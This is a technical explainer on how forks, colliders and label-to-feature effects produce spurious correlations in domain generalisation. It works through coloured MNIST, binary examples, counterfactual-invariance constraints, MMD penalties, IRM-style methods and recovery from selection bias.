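# Forks and colliders as causes of spurious correlation in domain generalisation

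## Domain generalisation and how to read a causal graph

Domain generalisation is the task of learning a predictor from several sources of data so that it also works on a source that supplied no training data. Each source has its own distribution and is called a domain, or an "environment" in many papers. A domain might be one hospital, camera or website. Researchers study this task because classifiers are often accurate in the domains they learned from and much less accurate in a new one.

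*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the failure with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a neural network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape instead of the animal. It then fails on a picture of a cow on a sandy beach, which a person would easily recognise. Lighting can cause the same failure. *Learning Time-Aware Causal Representation for Model Generalization in Evolving Domains* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model used to detect whether a camera image contained a vehicle. Most of the images with vehicles were taken in the daytime and most of those without were taken in the evening or at night, and the model tended to predict "car" for any image taken in daylight.

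The shape of the cow is a stable feature, written C, whose relation to the label Y should hold in every domain. The pasture is a spurious feature, written S, which correlates with the label only because of how the data arose. Whether a correlation is spurious depends partly on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, illustrates this with photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds do spend more time near water, so the correlation between bird and background exists in the world, and it counts as spurious only because the classifier is supposed to use the bird. Other correlations exist only in the dataset, for instance when all the waterbird pictures happen to carry one photographer's signature.

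Ordinary training makes no distinction between C and S. Empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, pools the data from all the training domains and picks the predictor with the lowest average loss on the pool. Any feature that lowers the loss is welcome. Domain generalisation has a harder target. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, write it as

min over f of max over e of R_e(f),

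where R_e(f) is the average loss of predictor f in domain e, and the maximum runs over all domains, including those with no training data. Nobody can solve this for arbitrary domains, since a new domain could simply reverse every label. Something has to stay fixed. The usual assumption, which Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, state explicitly, is that P(Y | C) is the same everywhere while the relation between S and Y may change.

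In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues distinguish "diversity shift", where the new domain contains feature values that the training domains never had, from "correlation shift", where the values are familiar but their relation to the label has changed. Forks and colliders explain correlation shift.

### Coloured MNIST

The standard small example of a correlation shift is coloured MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. The recipe has four steps:

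1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label Y.
3. Choose a colour by copying Y, then flip the colour with a probability that depends on the domain: 0.2 in the first training domain, 0.1 in the second, 0.9 in the test domain.
4. Paint the digit red if the colour code is 1 and green if it is 0.

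Colour therefore agrees with the label in 80% of the images in one training domain and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. A predictor that predicts the label from colour alone scores about 85% on the pooled training data and 10% in the test domain, far worse than chance. A predictor that recognises every digit and ignores colour scores 75% in all three domains, because step 2 made a quarter of the labels disagree with the digit.

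Adding shape to colour does not raise training accuracy either. Colour is right and shape wrong in 0.85 × 0.25, or about 21%, of the pooled training images; shape is right and colour wrong in 0.15 × 0.75, or about 11%. When the two cues disagree, colour is therefore right nearly twice as often as shape. Shape can still change the predictor's confidence, but the most accurate decision on the training data always follows colour. ERM is therefore working correctly when it learns colour, and networks trained this way come close to the calculated accuracies, with 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test domain.

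The label noise added in step 2 gives a model a reason to use colour. Without it, shape would predict the label perfectly, and a model could reach zero training error without using colour at all. With the noise, the only sign that colour is unreliable is the difference between 80% and 90%, and a learner that pools the two domains discards that information.

The original coloured MNIST benchmark, which people often use as a stand-in for spurious correlation in general, is neither a fork nor a collider. In step 3, the code sets the colour from the label. No hidden third factor influences both, and no filter decides which images to keep. Robey and colleagues accordingly draw the label as a cause of the coloured image. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) likewise say that the original benchmark relies on an effect of the label, and they built separate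 versions in which a confounder or a selection step produces the correlation.

### Graphs and interventions

A causal graph has one node per variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. Behind the arrows stand equations. Each variable is a function of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and of its own noise term, and the noise terms are independent of one another. For coloured MNIST the equations are nearly the program itself:

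- Y ← (1 if the digit C is 5 or more, else 0), flipped with probability 0.25
- S ← Y, flipped with probability p_e
- X ← the image of digit C in colour S

The graph is C → Y → S. C and S also have arrows into the image X, and the domain E has an arrow into S because the domain fixes p_e.

An intervention replaces one or more of these equations and leaves the others alone. The notation do(S = red) means deleting the colour equation and painting every digit red. This differs from observing red. In the second training domain, P(Y = 1 | S = red) is about 0.9, because most red digits have label 1, while P(Y = 1 | do(S = red)) is about 0.5, because painting a digit doesn't change its label. Arjovsky and colleagues treat domains as interventions, so each domain is the same system with some equations changed. In coloured MNIST, only the flip rate in the equation for S changes between the training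 and test domains.

### Chain, fork and collider

A causal graph also has implications for data collected without intervention. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) links the graph to such data by assuming that each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. This is called the causal Markov assumption. Judea Pearl's d-separation rule follows from it and lets us read independence off the arrows. To use the rule, we need only the three ways a path can pass through a middle node.

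In a chain, A → B → D, A affects D through B. For example, rain makes the street wet, and a wet street makes cars skid, so rain and skidding are correlated over the year. But if rain causes skids in no other way, then among days when the street is wet, knowing whether rain or something else made it wet doesn't help predict skids. Conditioning on B, which means looking only at cases with the same value of B, closes the path.

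In a fork, A ← B → D, the middle node is a common cause. Schölkopf and colleagues mention the correlation between storks and human births. A plausible common cause is the size of the country, since large countries have room for more of both. The number of storks can help predict the number of births, but importing storks would not increase births. Among countries of equal size the correlation should vanish, because size was its only source. In symbols, P(A, D | B) = P(A | B) P(D | B).

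In a collider, A → B ← D, the causes A and D can be independent overall but become correlated when we condition on their common effect, B. Suppose it rains on half of all days, a cleaning truck passes on half of all days regardless of the weather, and either one wets the street, but nothing else does. Over all days, the truck and the rain are independent. Among days with a wet street, they are negatively correlated. If the truck did not pass, it must have rained, but if it did pass, the chance of rain is only one half.

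If A and D are independent and only cases with B = 1 remain, then P(A, D | B = 1) is proportional to P(A) P(D) P(B = 1 | A, D). This selection makes A and D dependent unless the last factor splits into a part that depends only on A and a part that depends only on D. For example, a filter that depends only on A creates no correlation between A and D.

A set of variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle node is in the set, or a collider that is not in the set and has no descendants in it. If the set blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given the set. If any path stays open, they are generally dependent given the set, barring an exact cancellation. Descendants matter because they give information about the collider. For example, looking only at days with many skids indirectly selects for days with a wet street.

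Coloured MNIST gives the rule some exercise. Between the domain and the label runs the path E → S ← Y. The colour S is a collider on this path, which blocks it, so the balance of labels is the same in every domain. Condition on colour and the path opens: the probability that a red digit has label 1 is about 0.8, 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the domain. Condition on the digit C instead and every path from E to Y stays blocked, so the relation between digit and label is the same everywhere. That is the formal sense in which shape is stable here and colour is not. (A node is a collider only relative to a path. The link between S and Y themselves is still a plain arrow.)

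### Three ways to link S and Y

A spurious feature S can correlate with the label through any of three mechanisms, which Kaur and colleagues draw side by side. Two of the examples below come from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021), which studies text classifiers. In one, the label is the number of "helpful" votes on a product review and S is the review's sentiment. In the other, the label is a film's rating and S is the film's genre.

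| Mechanism | Graph | Example | What can change in a new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-to-feature effect | Y → S | The code of coloured MNIST picks a colour to match the label | The flip rate |
| Fork | S ← L → Y | People who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothes, so books attract both warm reviews and helpful votes | The share of books |
| Collider | S → K ← Y | A film enters the dataset only if it has 100 reviews; most romantic comedies reach that number, but only excellent horror films do | The entry rule |

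In the fork, L is a latent common cause, which means the dataset does not record it. In the collider, K = 1 marks the samples that entered the dataset. Every sample a model is given has K = 1, so the data are conditioned on K before any analysis begins.

A label-to-feature effect, a fork and a collider can produce identical data. Take a binary label Y and a binary feature S, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If S copies Y with an 18% error rate, the two agree in 82% of samples. If S and Y each independently copy a hidden fair coin L with 90% accuracy, they agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 of samples, which is also 82%. If S and Y are unrelated, but the collector keeps every sample in which they agree and only 22% of those in which they differ, they agree in 1/1.22 of the final dataset, or about 82%. No number of (S, Y) pairs from a single domain can distinguish these cases. Interventions can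 help, since forcing the label to a new value changes S only under the label-to-feature effect, but few people who train classifiers can do this.

The choice of graph tends to rest on assumptions about how the data arose, and these vary even for the standard examples. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute the green pastures behind cows to selection bias, which is a collider. Ahuja and colleagues draw two graphs of an animal's shape, background colour and label, one with a hidden confounder and one in which the label causes the background. For the waterbirds, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses a fork whose common cause is the bird's own characteristics, which are the stable feature. All of these graphs are reasonable, but the choice matters because, as Veitch and colleagues prove, a fork and a collider can require different constraints on what the model learns.

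Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Many authors call any misleading feature a "confounder", whatever produced it, and Kaur and colleagues call a shift "causal" when the label causes the spurious feature. For the spurious feature S and the stable feature C, Veitch and colleagues write Z and X_Z^⊥, Kaur and colleagues write A and X_c, He and colleagues write Z_s and Z_c, and Ye and colleagues write Z₂ and Z₁. Veitch and colleagues also use S for the selection event, which is K here, and U for the common cause, which is L here.

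### Predicting effects and predicting causes

The arrow between the label and the informative part of the input can point either way, however S and Y come to be linked. Schölkopf and colleagues call prediction causal when the input causes the label, and anti-causal when the label causes the input. They argue that the direction matters, on the assumption that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect does not depend on how often each value of the cause occurs. If X causes Y, then P(Y | X) should stay the same when the mix of inputs changes. If Y causes X, the stable quantity is P(X | Y), and P(Y | X) changes whenever the mix of labels does.

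*Error Asymmetry in Causal and Anticausal Regression* (2016) illustrates the difference with rain and wet streets. Suppose the street is wet on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones, in every town. A forecaster who predicts wetness from rain can use those two numbers anywhere. Someone who infers rain from a wet street can't use the same probability in every town, because it depends on how often it rains. Where it rains every second day, a wet street means rain with probability 0.9. Where it rains one day in ten, that probability is 0.5.

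Deciding which case a dataset belongs to is often harder than the definitions suggest. Schölkopf and colleagues classify handwritten digits as anti-causal because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. Arjovsky and colleagues close their paper with an invented conversation in which one student disagrees, arguing that most image labels come from annotators who look at the pixels, so the pixels cause the label. If the annotators are consistent and work the same way in every domain, P(Y | X) is stable and ERM has a good chance of succeeding. The other student replies with the example of an X-ray whose label comes from a biopsy on the same patient, not from someone looking at the image. I think the two students are talking about different labels, since the writer's intention causes the image and the image then causes the annotator's label.

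Text raises the same problem. In Veitch and colleagues' examples, a product review's text causes its helpful votes, but a film review's star rating causes its text, since the reviewer's opinion comes first. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) sorts common language tasks on this basis. A task is causal if it predicts labels that annotators add after the text is written, and anti-causal if it predicts hidden properties that gave rise to the text. Some tasks, such as machine translation, cannot be classified without knowing how the data was produced, and translation training sets typically mix both directions.

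## Proofs of what each mechanism implies for learning

A fork and a collider can produce the same correlation between S and Y but different relationships between S and the stable feature C. This difference determines which constraint suits a learned predictor and how reweighting affects the data. A coin example shows this with simple arithmetic, and the general theorems follow the same pattern.

### A worked example in binary variables

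Take two datasets in which every variable is 0 or 1 and C causes Y.

In the fork dataset, C and L are independent fair coin flips, and S equals L. Y equals C with probability 1/2 and equals L otherwise.

In the collider dataset, C and S are independent fair coins, and Y equals C with probability 0.75. The collector keeps every sample with S = Y, but only one in three samples with S ≠ Y.

Y agrees with C in 75% of samples in both datasets, and it agrees with S in 75% as well. For the fork, Y matches C whenever it copies C and half the time otherwise. For the collider, S matches Y in half of all samples before the filter and in 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5/3), or 75%, of the samples that remain. The differences appear only when we look at all three variables together. Out of every 32 samples, the expected counts are:

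| C | S | Fork, Y = 1 | Fork, Y = 0 | Collider, Y = 1 | Collider, Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 9 |

In the fork dataset, each combination of C and S occurs 8 times, so C and S are independent. However, they are dependent among samples with Y = 1. When S is 0 in these samples, C must be 1, because Y copies its value from either C or S. When S is 1, C is 1 in only 8 of the 12 samples.

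The collider dataset has the opposite pattern. C is 1 in 10 of the 16 samples with S = 1 but only 6 of the 16 with S = 0, so C and S are dependent. Among samples with Y = 1, however, C is 1 in three quarters of cases whether S is 1 (9 of 12) or 0 (3 of 4). The fork therefore gives C ⊥ S and the collider gives C ⊥ S | Y, where ⊥ means independence.

A label-to-feature effect produces exactly the same counts as the collider if Y equals C with probability 0.75, S equals Y with probability 0.75, and every sample is kept. An anti-causal fork also produces these counts if S equals a fair coin L, Y equals L with probability 0.75, and C, now an effect of the label, equals Y with probability 0.75. Of these four graphs, only the fork in the causal direction produces a different joint distribution of C, S and Y.

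### Reweighting the two datasets

A common way to repair a spurious correlation is to reweight the samples until S and Y are independent. Each sample gets the weight P(S)P(Y)/P(S, Y), which in both datasets is 2/3 if S = Y and 2 if S ≠ Y.

For the collider, reweighting exactly undoes the filter, since each sample with S ≠ Y gets three times the weight of one with S = Y. Before reweighting, P(Y = 1 | C = 1, S) was 0.9 for S = 1 and 0.5 for S = 0. Afterwards it is 0.75 for both, as in the original population, so S no longer helps a model predict Y.

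For the fork, the same weights remove the dependence between S and Y only by creating a new one between S and C, and this biases the estimate of P(Y = 1 | C = 1). The samples with C = 1 and Y = 1 have a total weight of 8 × 2/3 + 4 × 2, or 13.3, while those with C = 1 and Y = 0 have a weight of 4 × 2/3, or 2.7. This raises P(Y = 1 | C = 1) from its correct value of 0.75 to 0.83. S also remains informative about Y when C is known. With C = 1, the probability that Y = 1 is 1 if S = 1 and 0.75 if S = 0.

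### When the stable feature's relation to the label changes

If a new domain has the fork's structure but L is 1 with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5, P(Y = 1 | C = 1) rises from 0.75 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and P(Y = 1 | C = 0) rises from 0.25 to 0.4. Even the stable feature C now has a different relation to the label, because L is a cause of Y and is not an input to the predictor.

In this case, using S would help. Since S equals L, P(Y | C, S) is the same in both domains, so a predictor that uses S stays correct. Ignoring S protects against a different shift, in which S no longer equals L, for instance because somebody starts to set S at random.

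A filter can change P(Y | C) too. The collider's filter left it alone because it kept the same share of samples with Y = 1 as with Y = 0. Suppose it instead keeps everything except two thirds of the samples with S = 1 and Y = 0. All samples with Y = 1 survive, but only two thirds of those with Y = 0. If C affects selection only through Y, and C and S are independent given Y, then

odds(Y = 1 | C, K = 1) = odds(Y = 1 | C) × P(K = 1 | Y = 1) / P(K = 1 | Y = 0).

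Here the last ratio is 1.5, so the odds at C = 1 rise from 3 to 4.5 and the probability rises from 0.75 to 0.82. At C = 0 the probability rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

*Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) explains this with a "virtual collider". Y is a collider because it has two causes, C and a noise term. Selection on Y conditions on a descendant of Y, which can make C and the noise dependent. In the example, before filtering, the noise makes Y differ from C in 25% of samples, whatever the value of C. After the lopsided filter, Y differs from C in 18% of samples with C = 1 and 33% of those with C = 0. Without noise, C would determine Y and no filter could change P(Y | C).

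### The constraint for each graph

Veitch and colleagues generalise the example to inputs such as text, where C and S are not already separated. They call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to S if f(X(s)) = f(X(s′)) for all values s and s′, where X(s) is what the input would have been if S had been s. For example, a review classifier is counterfactually invariant to sentiment if rewriting a review in a gloomier tone never changes its prediction. They define C as the part of the input that S does not affect, prove that this part is well defined if S is discrete, and show that f is invariant exactly when it depends on C alone.

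Nobody observes the same review written in two moods by the same person, so it is usually impossible to check this property directly. An invariant predictor does, however, inherit every independence that C satisfies, and those are visible in ordinary data if someone has recorded S. Their Theorem 3.2 lists them:

| Direction | S and Y share a hidden cause | Selection depends on S and Y |
|---|---|---|
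| Causal (C → Y) | f(X) ⊥ S | f(X) ⊥ S given Y, if the association is purely spurious |
| Anti-causal (Y → C) | f(X) ⊥ S given Y | f(X) ⊥ S given Y |

The proof follows from the paths in each graph. In the causal fork, C and S are connected through C → Y ← L → S. Y is a collider that blocks this path, so C ⊥ S, and conditioning on Y would open the path. Under selection in the causal direction, the path is C → Y → K ← S. The data are already conditioned on K, which opens the path, and conditioning on Y closes it. In the anti-causal graphs, the path leaves Y through an arrow into C, so Y is never a collider between C and S, and conditioning on Y blocks the path under either mechanism.

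"Purely spurious" means that Y ⊥ X | C, S, so once C and S are known, the rest of the input carries no further information about the label. Product reviews can violate this. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which is more helpful, so sentiment influences the label through the text. This creates the path S → length → Y ← C. The path is blocked at Y, which is a collider, but the conditional constraint would open it. Therefore, only the causal case with selection needs the assumption.

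If a fork and a filter act together in the causal direction, neither constraint holds, because conditioning on Y closes the filter's path but opens the fork's. C may also share a common cause with S, for example if cheerful people write about different topics. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that in that case their constraints discard more information than necessary.

### When an invariant predictor carries over to a new domain

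Passing the invariance test does not guarantee that a predictor will perform well elsewhere. Theorem 4.2 of Veitch and colleagues gives conditions under which the best invariant predictor in the training domain is also the best invariant predictor in a new one. It assumes squared error or cross-entropy loss, the same causal graph in both domains and the same P(Y). Only the distribution of L or the selection rule may change. The conclusion then holds in any of three cases:

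1. The data are anti-causal.
2. The data are causal, possibly with selection but without a fork, and the association is purely spurious.
3. The data are causal, possibly with a fork but without selection, the association is purely spurious, and Y = g(C) + h(L) + noise, where the noise averages zero at every value of C.

The best invariant predictor under these losses is E[Y | C], so the proof only needs to show that E[Y | C] is the same in both domains. In the anti-causal case, P(Y | C) is proportional to P(C | Y)P(Y) by Bayes' rule. P(C | Y) is stable because Y separates C from both L and K, and P(Y) is stable by assumption. The same argument applies to the causal case with selection.

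For the causal fork, additivity gives E[Y | C] = g(C) + E[h(L)], because L and C are independent. The constant E[h(L)] equals E[Y] − E[g(C)], and under the theorem's assumptions neither term changes across domains. The fork dataset is additive, with g(C) = C/2 and h(L) = L/2, but its shift breaks the assumption that P(Y = 1) stays fixed. P(Y = 1) rose from 0.5 to 0.65, which moved the prediction at C = 1 from 0.75 to 0.9.

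A fork can satisfy the conditions if L has several parts. Let L be a pair of fair coins, where S copies the first coin and Y copies either C or the second coin with equal probability. If the coins always match in training and always differ in the new domain, then S agrees with Y 75% of the time in training and 25% in the new domain, while P(Y = 1 | C = 1) stays at 0.75. Ignoring S is the right response to this kind of shift.

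Without additivity, a fork can reverse the relation between C and Y while P(Y) stays the same. Suppose C is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y equals C when L = 0 and the opposite of C when L = 1. Then P(Y = 1) is 1/2 in every domain. If L is 1 in 10% of training samples and 90% of test samples, C equals Y in 90% of training samples but only 10% of test samples, and no constraint on S can prevent the resulting failure.

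The best invariant predictor is also not always the best in the worst case. Veitch and colleagues give a counterexample in which the label causes the input and X = 1 only if both Y and S are 1. X depends on S, so an invariant predictor must ignore it and output a constant, even though X = 1 proves that Y = 1 in every domain. They show in Theorem 4.4 that the best invariant predictor is also the best in the worst case if the association is purely spurious and no value of S determines the label (they call this second condition "overlap"). Under these conditions, any predictor that does better by using S in one domain does worse in another where the correlation is reversed.

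### Penalties for enforcing the constraints

To enforce a constraint, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss. Their penalty uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which measures how far apart two distributions are. For distributions P and Q and a kernel k, a function that scores the similarity of two points,

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)],

where p and p′ are independent draws from P, and q and q′ are independent draws from Q. If draws from the two distributions resemble each other as much as draws from the same one, the terms cancel. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if P = Q.

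For binary S and Y, the two penalties are:

- marginal penalty = MMD(P(f(X) | S = 0), P(f(X) | S = 1))
- conditional penalty = MMD(P(f(X) | S = 0, Y = 0), P(f(X) | S = 1, Y = 0)) + MMD(P(f(X) | S = 0, Y = 1), P(f(X) | S = 1, Y = 1))

Training then minimises cross-entropy + λ × penalty, where λ sets the strength of the penalty, which is estimated from each small batch of data. In research on algorithmic fairness, where S is a protected attribute such as sex, the marginal constraint is called demographic parity and the conditional constraint is called equalised odds.

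The conditional penalty is harder to estimate because it divides each batch by label as well as by S. With many labels, some groups contain few samples, and with a continuous label there are no groups. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) proposes CIRCE, a single measure that avoids a separate comparison for each label. Under certain conditions, CIRCE is zero if and only if conditional independence holds.

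In the worked example, the wrong penalty can lower accuracy from 75% to 50%. Suppose a network must compress C and S into an embedding H, a deterministic function of both, that satisfies a constraint exactly. In the fork dataset, only a constant H satisfies H ⊥ S | Y, so the conditional constraint reduces accuracy to 50%. In the collider dataset, the only non-constant H with H ⊥ S indicates whether C and S agree, which carries no information about Y, so the marginal constraint also reduces accuracy to 50%. The matching constraint allows H = C, which gives 75% accuracy.

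A weaker version of the wrong penalty can make a model depend on S in new ways. In the collider dataset, C is more often 1 when S is 1, so a model that uses C can have the same average prediction for both values of S only if it also uses S to compensate. In the fork dataset, a penalty that compares only average predictions within each label does not penalise the predictions that ERM learns from the reweighted fork data, even though those predictions still rise with S.

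Even the right penalty does not guarantee that a trained model ignores S. In the fork dataset, the function "C and S agree" is independent of S, although flipping S always changes its value. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) extends this point to discrete causal models in general. It shows that among the models that satisfy the required independences, those with a counterfactually invariant predictor have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from that set would almost certainly not have one. This matters less in practice because training also minimises prediction error, and "C and S agree" does not predict the label in the fork dataset.

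### Why no single constraint fits every mechanism

Kaur and colleagues extend the analysis to data with several domains and several spurious features. In their main graph, C causes Y, while C and the spurious features together produce the input X. Proposition 3.1 lists the independences that C satisfies for each way a spurious feature can relate to the label:

| Relation of S to Y | C ⊥ S | C ⊥ S given Y | C ⊥ E |
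|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, such as the rotation of a digit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Label-to-feature effect | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fork | Yes | No | Yes |
| Selection | No | Yes | No |

The entries for S follow from the paths already described, plus the chain C → Y → S for a label-to-feature effect. The last column shows whether C has the same distribution in every domain. Under selection, this distribution can differ between domains, because a domain that changes S also changes which samples pass the filter. The open path is C → Y → K ← S, which continues from S to E.

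No column contains four yeses, so for any fixed independence constraint on the embedding, S and Y, some mechanism makes the constraint false for C. This is the core of Theorem 3.1. The theorem also relies on Theorem 2.1, which shows that violating a true constraint is harmful. If a predictor violates an independence that C satisfies, it cannot be a function of C alone and must depend on S. The proof then constructs two distributions with the same P(Y), P(S) and P(C) but a different P(S | Y), and the predictor's risk differs between them. An algorithm with one built-in constraint therefore fails to keep its risk constant on some datasets, even if there is only one spurious feature.

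Both theorems assume that P(Y | C) is the same in every domain, which restricts the mechanisms they cover. Kaur and colleagues note in a footnote that, under selection, either C must determine Y completely or the noise between C and Y must be independent of the features that drive the selection. The lopsided filter above meets neither condition. The theorems also cover only some changes in forks, even though L is a hidden cause of Y in every fork. They cover a change in how S depends on L, but not the change from P(L = 1) = 0.5 to 0.8, because that changes P(Y | C).

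The table also assumes that C has no other link to the domain. There often is one, for example when more women visit one hospital than another. C and S are then connected through E, and by Corollary 3.1 only constraints that also condition on E still hold. In practice, this means computing the penalty separately within each domain and adding the results.

Kaur and colleagues used these results to build an algorithm called Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM). The user must specify how each spurious feature relates to the label. CACM then applies the marginal MMD penalty to features related by a fork, and the conditional penalty to those related by selection or by an effect of the label on the feature. For other causal graphs, it searches for a set of observed variables that separates C from each spurious feature.

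### Constraints that use only the domain label

Most datasets don't record S, but they often record the domain E that each sample came from. Many domain generalisation algorithms therefore constrain how the embedding relates to E rather than to S. The table below combines Kaur and colleagues' classification of algorithms with a theorem from *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022).

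| Constraint | Algorithms | What the algorithms equalise across domains | Graph in which C satisfies the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| H ⊥ E | MMD, CORAL, DANN | The distribution of embeddings | Confounded outcome |
| H ⊥ E given Y | C-MMD, CDANN | The distribution of embeddings within each label | Anti-causal |
| Y ⊥ E given H | IRM, VREx | The relation between embedding and label | Confounded descendant |

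CORAL, short for correlation alignment, matches the covariances of the embeddings. DANN, a domain-adversarial neural network, trains a classifier to predict the domain from the embedding and trains the embedding to make that prediction fail. C-MMD and CDANN apply MMD and DANN within each label. IRM, invariant risk minimisation, looks for an embedding on which the same predictor is optimal in every domain, and VREx penalises differences in loss between domains. Most of these methods match only one statistic, such as a mean or a variance, so they enforce a weaker condition than full independence.

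In all three of Wang and Veitch's graphs, a hidden common cause L links S to Y, and the distribution of L varies between domains. Their anti-causal example is a system that screened retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. Both the disease and the room's lighting affect the image. If staff leave the light on more often for patients with poor eyesight, lighting becomes correlated with the diagnosis, to a degree that can vary by clinic. In the confounded-outcome graph, C and L both affect Y, as with helpfulness votes on reviews. In the confounded-descendant graph, the input contains both causes and effects of the label, as a set of medical tests might, and P(Y | C) is the same in every domain. Wang and Veitch prove that their definition of a domain shift with an invariant part allows only these three families of graphs.

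Under the definition, every spurious correlation comes from a fork, so the theorem doesn't cover domains that differ in their filters. If domains differ only in how they select on S and Y, then C and E are connected through Y and the conditioned collider K, and conditioning on Y blocks this path. The path rules therefore suggest H ⊥ E given Y as the appropriate constraint for prediction in either direction, provided the association is purely spurious.

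A constraint on E can resemble a constraint on S but serve a different purpose. Veitch and colleagues call their match in the anti-causal case essentially a coincidence. For example, a review classifier should perhaps ignore sentiment, but its output need not stay the same if the same reviewer had posted on a different website.

#### IRM and the balance of labels

If the fork dataset's training domains have P(L = 1) = 0.5 and 0.8, a method that enforces the third constraint, Y ⊥ E | H, would keep the spurious feature. P(Y = 1 | C = 1) is 0.75 in the first domain and 0.9 in the second, so H = C violates the constraint, but the pair (C, S) satisfies it because S reveals L. Wang and Veitch conclude more generally that no embedding typically satisfies IRM's condition in the confounded-outcome graph, because the relation between input and label can differ arbitrarily between domains.

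In anti-causal data, IRM's condition usually fails for another reason. P(C | Y) is stable, but P(Y | C) also depends on how common each label is. Wang and Veitch fix this by weighting each sample by P₀(Y)/P_e(Y), where P₀ is a reference distribution, so that every domain has the same balance of labels. They note that IRM users routinely do this without documenting it, and that the reweighting changes the causal structure the method assumes. It is critical even for the toy example in the original IRM paper.

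How well the invariant embedding predicts also depends on the graph. In the confounded-descendant case, the best predictor built on it is optimal in every domain. In the anti-causal case, the predictor's risk in a new domain is the training risk with each sample weighted by the new frequency of its label divided by the old one. If no label becomes more than 1.5 times as common, the risk grows by at most a factor of 1.5. In the confounded-outcome case, Wang and Veitch can give no guarantee without further assumptions such as additivity.

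Data augmentation does not require us to choose a graph. If we can edit S without changing C, we can add a copy of each training sample for every possible value of S. P(Y = 1 | C = 1) is then 0.75 for every value of S in both the fork and the collider dataset. Wang and Veitch prove that such complete augmentation recovers the best invariant predictor in all of their graphs if either the association is purely spurious or training forces all edited versions of an input to have the same embedding. The edits are difficult to make, however. For instance, changing the colour of a bird in a photograph may change its species.

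#### Extensions since 2024

In *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024) enforce the conditional constraint without a record of S. They train two embeddings, one for C and one for S. Together the embeddings must preserve all the information in C and S, and within each domain they must be independent of each other given the label. Under assumptions that include linear mechanisms, Salaudeen and Koyejo prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for recovering C.

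Their graphs include label-to-feature effects in both directions of prediction, and a fork in which C itself is the common cause, S ← C → Y. In that fork, S adds no information about Y once C is known, and they rely on earlier work showing that ERM suffices. They exclude other sources of spurious correlation, including the one in the fork dataset. Their method would impose the wrong constraint on that dataset, because C and S are dependent given Y.

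*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) strengthens the argument against a fixed constraint by proving that an embedding which predicts the label can satisfy only the invariance that belongs to the true causal structure. Imposing all of the constraints together is therefore not a safe option. The paper also repeats an older warning that methods such as DANN fail when label frequencies differ between domains. If 10% of patients are ill at one hospital and 50% at another, an embedding with the same distribution at both hospitals cannot perfectly separate ill from healthy patients at each.

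For linear models, *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) identifies a type of fork that does no harm. If domains shift the features by adding to them, but do not act directly on the label or the hidden variable, then the label's average given its observed causes is the same in every domain, and so is the risk of the predictor based on those causes. A hidden common cause therefore does not by itself make C's relation to the label unstable. In the fork dataset, that relation was unstable because the distribution of L changed.

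Requiring invariance can also make predictions worse. Proofs that the invariant predictor is best usually allow arbitrarily large shifts in S, but a real shift may be mild. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) analyses a linear example in which a parameter t sets the size of the shift. When t is at most √(3/2), or about 1.22, a model with all the features outperforms both of the invariant models in the comparison. In the same example, methods such as IRM and VREx, which learn invariance from the source domains alone, produce a model whose error in the target domain has no upper bound.

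### Recovering the population from selected data

We can also try to recover the relation between x and y that held before the filter, which is more ambitious than making a predictor ignore S. Bareinboim and colleagues call P(y | x) recoverable if the causal graph allows us to compute it from the selected data alone. They prove (Theorem 1) that this is possible if and only if K ⊥ Y | X. If selection depends only on the input, then P(y | x) = P(y | x, K = 1). A film dataset without any comedies meets this condition if the input includes the genre. If the label affects selection directly, no method can recover P(y | x) without further assumptions, however large the sample.

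The proof for selection on the label uses two populations that produce the same data. In the first, Y is a fair coin at every value of x, and the collector keeps 90% of the samples with Y = 1 and 30% of those with Y = 0. In the second, Y is 1 with probability 0.75 at every value of x, and selection does not depend on Y. In both selected datasets, 75% of the labels are 1 at every value of x. Since the selected data are identical but P(y | x) differs between the populations, no estimator can be right about both populations. A randomised experiment would not solve this, because randomisation removes the influence of common causes but not of selection that happens afterwards.

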